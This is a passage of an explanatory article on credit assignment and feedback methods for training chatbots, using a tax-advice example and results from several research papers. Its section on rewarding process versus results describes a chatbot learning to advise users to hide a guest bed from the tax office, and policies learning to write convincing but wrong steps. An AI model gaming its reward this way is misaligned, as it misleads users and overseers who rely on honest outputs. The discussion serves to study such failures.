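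3. It gives success a value of 1 and failure 0, and works backwards. Each situation's value is the average of the values that follow it, multiplied by 0.95 to favour shorter routes. Leaving out that factor, the starting value is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after asking and falls to 0.25 after answering at once.
4. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of the value. Asking gets log(0.75/0.5) = +0.41 and answering at once gets log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69.
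5. The software rescales these credits among steps that start from the same situation, which here gives +1 and −1. It then adds the attempt's overall credit, which is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

| First step | Credit if the attempt succeeds | Credit if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the room | +2 | 0 |
| Answer at once | 0 | −2 |

GRPO alone would have penalised the question in the failed attempt and rewarded the hasty answer that happened to succeed, but here both end up at zero.

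Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On ALFWorld, a language model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded on 95.7% of tasks after training with the method, compared with 71.1% after GRPO. The extra calculations took less than 0.1% of the training time. When the researchers replaced the average in step 3 with the best value that followed each situation, success fell to 90.1%, since one lucky continuation can make a step look good.

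*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method, HCAPO, that uses the language model itself to assign credit. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the model's input and measures the probability the model then gives each of its earlier steps. Steps with a higher probability than the attempt's average get more credit. This works even for situations that occurred only once, where GraphHCA has nothing to compare. However, it takes about 8% of the training time and, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, depends on how well the model reasons.

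In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, the model keeps summaries of its work and cites the steps that mattered. The method then compares these citations across attempts. A step gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed one does, and may get an extra penalty in the opposite case. Two searches count as the same step if they find mostly the same documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult document searches, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% with Self-Credit, against 41.4% with the best competing method. The test has only 83 questions, so the lead is about five questions. Without the extra penalties, the score dropped to 34.9%.

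| Method | Test and model size | GRPO | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| GraphHCA | WebShop, 7 billion | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| HCAPO | WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% |

The figures are comparable only within a row. On WebShop, plain GRPO scored higher in Zhu and colleagues' experiments than HCAPO did in Tan and colleagues', so differences in the training set-up can matter as much as the method. Assigning credit more finely can also lower scores. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing, Yin and colleagues found that GiGPO, an older method that assigns credit to individual steps, scored 13.3%, while GRPO scored 34.3%.

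Combining credit for whole attempts with credit for individual steps seems to work best. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model succeeded on 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with whole-attempt credit alone and 84.6% with step credit alone. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%. Giving step credit more weight wherever the model's output was unusually surprising raised that to 96.9%, though this last gain was measured on a single trained model.

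All these methods were easier to use in simulations than they would be on tax returns. In a simulated shop, the result is available within seconds and the policy can try again, while the illustrator files once a year. GraphHCA's formula also assumes that an action fully determines the next situation, but a chatbot's question doesn't determine the user's reply. If the chatbot asks a sensible question and the illustrator replies that she sleeps in her work room, the chance of success falls and the formula counts the drop against the question. To correct for this, the developer would have to average over many users' replies to the same question.

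### Causes outside the conversation

Even if a developer could divide credit perfectly among the parts of a conversation, they still wouldn't know whether the conversation caused the result. The tax office may have rejected the return because the user forgot to declare a bank account, or because an unusually strict official read it. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the developer needs to know what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

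Random assignment can show this for groups. Suppose software flips a coin for each user to decide whether to advise a diary of working hours or a short note. Bank accounts and strict officials don't influence the coin, so on average they affect both groups equally. If everyone follows the advice and the office accepts 70% of returns in the diary group and 40% in the note group, the advice caused the 30-point difference, apart from chance.

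Without the coin, the same data can mislead. Suppose half the users are careful and half are in a hurry. The office accepts 85% of careful users' returns with a diary and 55% with a note. For hurried users, it accepts 55% with a diary and 25% with a note, so the diary adds 30 percentage points for both groups. If the chatbot recommends diaries to 80% of careful users and 20% of hurried ones, and notes to the rest, the office accepts 79% of returns after diary advice and 31% after note advice. The diary then seems to add 48 points. If the chatbot instead recommends diaries to 20% of careful users and 80% of hurried ones, the diary seems to add only 12.

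In practice, many users ignore advice. Suppose 60% of the diary group and 10% of the note group keep a diary. The advice persuaded half of the users, so the difference in acceptance shrinks from 30 points to 15. The developer should still compare everyone according to the advice they received, because dropping those who ignored it would leave mostly careful users in the diary group. He can then divide 15 by 0.5 to recover the 30-point effect on the users the advice persuaded, provided the advice affected their returns only through the diary.

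To find out whether the chatbot is better than nothing, he needs a third group that receives only the tax office's own leaflet, because comparing two answers doesn't show this. If the office accepts 65% of that group's returns, the chatbot raises the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points with diary advice that everyone follows and lowers it by 25 points with note advice.

Group results still leave some doubt about each individual case. Of 100 users who relied on a note, the office rejects 60. It would have rejected 30 if they had all kept a diary instead. The note therefore caused at least 30 of the 60 rejections. It may have caused all 60, if the 30 users the office would have rejected with a diary are all among the 40 whose notes it accepted. For any one rejected user, the chance that the note caused the rejection is between 50% and 100%, and only details such as the office's letter can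 narrow that range.

Flipping coins can also solve the coverage problem. If the software flips separate coins for the diary advice and for an extra question about the work room, each option appears in half of the conversations, and the same reports can test both. The software doesn't need to flip a coin for the rent rule, because the law settles it. When the developer corrects a wrong answer for everyone, he can use people who asked about something else as a comparison group. If acceptances rise from 40% to 65% among people who asked about rent, and from 70% to 75% among people who asked about pensions, the correction probably accounts for about 20 of the 25 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

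### Rewarding the process or the result

Besides being faster and more precise, supervising the process can discourage methods that nobody would approve. A policy trained on results learns any method that produces them. Suppose the office accepts 70% of returns that honestly mention a guest bed in the work room and 80% of those that omit it. A chatbot trained on acceptances will learn to tell users not to mention the bed. An adviser who labels the steps would reject that advice immediately. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument about reasoning. Step labels directly reward reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas result labels also reward mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer.

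The reply is that people can approve steps that don't work. The adviser may find the short note adequate, and only the office's decisions show that it fails 60% of the time. She may also mark down a method because it is new to her. A policy trained on her labels can learn to write steps that only look sound, much as Wen and colleagues' models learnt to write more convincing wrong answers. Chen and colleagues add that developers may not notice, because the step scores used for training and testing can rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

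The objection to rewarding results is decisive when a method is wrong even if it succeeds, as with the hidden bed. The objection to step labels is stronger when nobody knows in advance what will work. For the tax chatbot, the adviser should therefore decide which steps are acceptable, and the developer should use results to choose among them. The developer can also keep some results out of training to test the adviser's judgement. If her marks rise while acceptances stay flat, she may be rewarding steps that make no difference. The chatbot has probably found something that the tax office overlooks if acceptances rise while her marks fall.

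## Using explanations, corrections and written rules

An adviser who marks a step as wrong usually knows why, but a step label doesn't record her reason. Suppose she writes under answer A, "Only the work room's share of the rent counts, and only if she uses the room for nothing else." Her comment contains most of answer B. A score of zero would make the chatbot write A less often, but it wouldn't show what to write instead.

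The difference matters most for questions the chatbot almost never gets right. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time. In nearly every group, all eight answers score zero, so GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, but a comment on one of the failed answers could still help.

### Learning to give the revised answer first

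A chatbot can often fix a mistake once a user points it out, but the next user gets the same mistake. *Self-distillation* trains a model to give the corrected answer without the comment. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use this procedure:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. A critic comments on the answer. The critic can be a person, a program or another model.
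3. The policy reads the question, its answer and the comment, and writes a revised answer.
4. A program or judge model scores the revision, and the software subtracts the average score of the first answers to that question.
5. If the result is positive, an update makes the revised answer more probable as a reply to the original question alone. If it is negative, the update makes it less probable.

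Step 4 needs to subtract the average score of the first answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0. If two of eight first answers are correct, and the comments lead to eight correct revisions, the first answers average 0.25 and the revisions average 1. Subtracting the first answers' average leaves each revision with 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average would leave each with zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

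Song and colleagues tried a second method, in which the policy learns to predict the critic's comments alongside ordinary training. They trained a model with 8 billion weights and tested its first answers, which it gave without seeing any comments. The mathematics figures come from the better of two training sets.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, with revisions | Self-distillation | Predicting comments |
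|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path, route puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix, grid puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench, stories scored from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Except on Binary Matrix, rewarding revisions without step 5 mostly made the policy better at using criticism, which it would not have when a user asked a new question. Self-distillation produced very large gains on two kinds of puzzle and small gains in mathematics.

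A model almost 30 times as large as the one being trained wrote all the comments. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the trained model did worse, so the content of the comments helped. But some of the improvement may come from a small model learning from a larger one. A tax adviser who comments on a chatbot's answers also knows more than the chatbot, but she can't comment on thousands of answers an hour.

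Programs can write the feedback too. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote code and a program returned an error message or a failed test. The policy did not write a revision. Instead, the software showed the same model the feedback and recalculated how probable each word of its original answer would now be. The credit for a word y_t is

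$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, f the feedback and y_{<t} the words before it. Suppose the chatbot is about to say how much of the rent the illustrator can deduct, and it gives "all" a probability of 60% and "part" 30%. After reading the adviser's comment, it would give "all" 5% and "part" 85%. The credits are log(0.05/0.6) = −2.48 for "all" and log(0.85/0.3) = +1.04 for "part". Words that the comment doesn't affect get a credit near zero, so the update concentrates on the mistake.

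On 131 programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when every word in an answer received the same average credit, so the written feedback helped even without word-level credit.

The method only works if the model can use the feedback. It did worse than GRPO with an older model of 1.5 billion weights. Training also eventually broke down when the copy that scored the words changed as fast as the copy being trained. Hübotter and colleagues kept the scoring copy close to its starting version, which raised the best accuracy from 36.1% to 50.6%.

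They also compared different kinds of feedback in a shorter run. Error messages alone led to 39.9% accuracy, correct solutions from the model's other attempts led to 42.6%, and the two together led to 48.3%. An adviser's criticism may likewise work better when the chatbot also receives a good answer.

### When real users write the feedback

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the same word-by-word method to messages from real people. They used 14,000 conversations in which a user had replied to a chatbot's answer, for example to complain about the format. The conversations came from a selection that kept about 3% of a larger collection because they contained signs of feedback. The researchers also trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random. These are the results for a model with 8 billion weights:

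| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and training on random conversations slightly lowered the score in mathematics and coding. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The method coped well with messages that weren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, it gave the words of the email almost no credit or blame.

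A mistaken user is a bigger problem. Suppose the chatbot gives answer B and the illustrator replies, "No, my friend deducted all of hers." If the model defers to her, the software will credit the words of answer A, and training will make A more common for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method serves the preferences of whoever wrote the reply. They also warn that it can't distinguish well-meant messages from attempts to manipulate the model.

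Simulated users produced much larger effects. When a language model played a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. One fixed taste is far easier to learn than the mixed wishes of thousands of people, so results like this poorly predict how a live product would perform. The term "user feedback" can also mislead. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a product recommender on written "user feedback" that a language model generated from customers' past reviews.

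### Edits and marked passages

If the adviser corrects answer A herself, her version and the original form a training pair, and no model has to interpret what she meant. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. Experts largely preferred other experts' edits to automatic ones, though automatic editing also showed promise.

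Training on edits is technically difficult because the original and edited answers share most of their words. DPO's loss can fall even when the chatbot becomes less likely to write the edited answer. For example, at β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659 if the edited answer becomes half as probable and the original a quarter as probable. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, DPO training on small edits sometimes failed catastrophically, and the researchers switched to a variant designed for similar pairs.

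In that study, a model made the edits by fixing the passages annotators disliked, one at a time. Four people then compared answers from differently trained models. The model trained on the fixes had an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons had a rating of 1465. This 169-point gap corresponds to the model trained on the fixes winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

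Most of the gain came from correcting the whole answer. Training only on the first fix in each answer gave a rating of 1525, while training on the original and the fully corrected answer gave 1612. Adding the intermediate versions raised the rating by another 22 points. To save effort, a developer can therefore have the model fix everything the adviser marked and train on one pair per answer.

### From a complaint to a rule

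An edit corrects one answer, while a written rule can score every answer. Suppose the illustrator complains, "It told me to claim the full rent and never asked how I use the room." The developer can turn her complaint into a rule in five steps:

1. The adviser confirms that the answer was wrong, since users sometimes complain about correct advice.
2. The developer describes the fault without reference to this user. The chatbot treated all rent as deductible and ignored how the tenant uses the room.
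3. He splits the rule into yes-or-no questions. Does the answer limit the deduction to the work room's share? Does it say, or ask, whether the user does anything else in the room?
4. He limits the rule to people who work in a rented home, so that it doesn't penalise correct advice about renting a shop.
5. He tests the questions on answers the adviser has already marked.

The two questions then join the judge model's rubric, so one complaint affects thousands of answers.

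Researchers can similarly turn many comments into a checklist. For the text-spans study, three people explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and later annotators ticked boxes for the reasons that applied. Ticking boxes is quicker than writing an explanation, and software can count the results, but an annotator who picks the nearest box may leave out what was unusual about her objection.

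More information is lost when a model judges answers against the rule. "You can deduct all of your rent, although limits may apply to work rooms" is wrong, but a careless judge might count it as mentioning the limit. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's answers follow the rule, and the judge passes 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 7% of all answers pass despite breaking the rule. If passing is worth two points and the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point has weight β = 1, the best policy follows the rule 65% of the time, but the share of answers that wrongly pass rises from 7% to 16%. The developer should read answers that pass as well as those that fail, and reword the judge's questions when the same kind of bad answer keeps passing.

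Software can also misinterpret simple instructions to move, which are usually easier to interpret than a complaint about tax. Yang and colleagues tested robot software that had learnt from pairs of movements, each with a phrase describing the difference. The software represented movements and phrases as lists of numbers. It could add the numbers for "move farther from the stove" to those for a movement to produce an imagined better movement. On new pairs in two simulations, it matched the phrase to the right direction of change 85% and 83% of the time.

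Users can also help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a model on each set. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias in a test covering nine social dimensions. Researchers still had to merge and reword the proposals before training, which required some interpretation. The tax chatbot's users could decide in the same way how many warnings an answer should contain.

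### Getting people to explain what went wrong

A developer can only use explanations that people are willing and able to give. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study how products ask for explanations. They inspected 40 products with generative AI and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Then 24 eBay employees assessed the feedback forms of a dozen products, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, eight ready-made categories and a free-text box.

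Users wanted both the categories and the text box. They thought categories would help the company send a report to the right team, while their own words would explain the problem. Some misread the box's label, "Do you have any other feedback?", as meaning that it was only for problems outside the list. A developer who uses that wording may get a category but no explanation.

The categories also overlapped. Employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Users who reported bias also ticked "offensive", and they mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. They doubted that they could recognise a legal violation. Frik and colleagues recommend merging such categories and writing "potential" before "legal, copyright, or privacy issue", so that users don't feel they need legal expertise. For the tax chatbot, "The tax office disagreed" is better than "Legally wrong", because the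 user knows whether it happened.

Some users with a serious problem to report ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they saw as a vote, and looked for another way to report it. A developer who reads only the comments attached to these ratings could miss the most serious problems. The study is useful for designing a feedback form, but it can't show how many people would fill one in, because participants received $50 and acted out problems the researchers had assigned. Nobody trained a model on their feedback.

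*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tried to get more from hired raters by first asking about their own lives. The study recruited 104 people to judge the harmfulness of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender, with ten posts each. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short story about a related conflict and discussed it with an AI interviewer for up to five turns. A model turned each conversation into a first-person account that the rater could consult while labelling. The other 44 went straight to the posts. Everyone explained each label in at least 50 words.

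| Measure | With interview | Without interview |
|---|---|---|
| Median session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |
| Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Variety of labels per post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Explanations that drew on the rater's own position | 50.8% | 20.8% |

The last row comes from a sample of 240 explanations. Carelessness seems an unlikely cause of the more varied labels, because it would tend to shorten explanations and sessions, and neither got shorter. On posts about gender, the labels spread out but the average rating hardly changed, because the interview was associated with harsher judgements from some people and milder ones from others. A developer who pays for the interviews and then averages the labels would lose most of the information the interviews added.

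More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers wrote the posts so that people with different experiences would disagree about them, and interviewed raters may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues also warn that the AI-written account may have led raters to adopt the model's version of their experience. The method suits questions that people can legitimately answer differently because of their lives, such as whether a letter about unpaid tax sounds threatening.

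### Testing whether richer feedback is better

Free text can contain much more information than a one-bit comparison, but a developer benefits only if interpretation and training preserve that information. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. In it, 24 people did tasks on 200 websites that two language models had built, then watched recordings of their sessions and wrote 341 complaints. An AI model, Gemini 3.8, watched 355 of the recordings and wrote 585 critiques. Other AI agents criticised the sites after using them or after reading their code.

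For each source of criticism, a coding agent revised the websites. The software then edited the record of how the original model had built each site, so that the model appeared to have written the better code the first time. After training on these records, each model built 14 new websites, and an AI agent attempted 184 tasks on them.

| Criticism used for training | Tasks completed, Inkling Small | Tasks completed, Qwen 3.8 27B |
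|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| People's written complaints | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemini's critiques of the recordings | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| AI agent that used the sites | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| AI agent that read the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

People's own words did worse than a model's account of what the same people had done. The amount of text doesn't explain the results. The agent that read the code wrote 2,979 critiques, far more than any other source, and these led to the best or joint-best repairs of existing sites but the worst models after training.

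The evidence against written complaints is still weak. With Inkling Small, the gap between complaints and recordings was 17 tasks. Each site had about 13 tasks, so one broken site could account for most of the gap. There were also fewer complaints than critiques of recordings, and AI agents both revised the sites and judged the tasks, which may have favoured criticism in a form that is easy for AI models to use. When six people compared the finished sites, the models trained on recordings did slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The study does show that it is possible to learn more from users without asking them to write more.

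Explanations are also harder to check than comparisons. In the text-spans study, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but almost never marked exactly the same passages. Two advisers can name different faults in answer A and both be right, so the developer can't treat a mismatch as an error. He also can't easily plant a test question with one obvious explanation. Raters may have a chatbot write their explanations, and Munir and colleagues disabled pasting to discourage this.

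A better way to check an explanation is to have the model revise an answer using the adviser's comment, then ask a second adviser to mark the original and the revision without knowing which is which. If the revision is no better, either the comment was wrong or the model misunderstood it, and the developer should leave the pair out of training.

He can test the value of extra detail in the same way. At the speeds measured in the text-spans study, ten hours of an adviser's time would produce 86 plain comparisons or 79 with marked passages and reasons. He could train one policy on each set and have the second adviser grade both policies' answers to new questions. The test should include questions the chatbot almost never gets right, because both answers in a comparison are often wrong on those questions, while an explanation can supply the missing rule.
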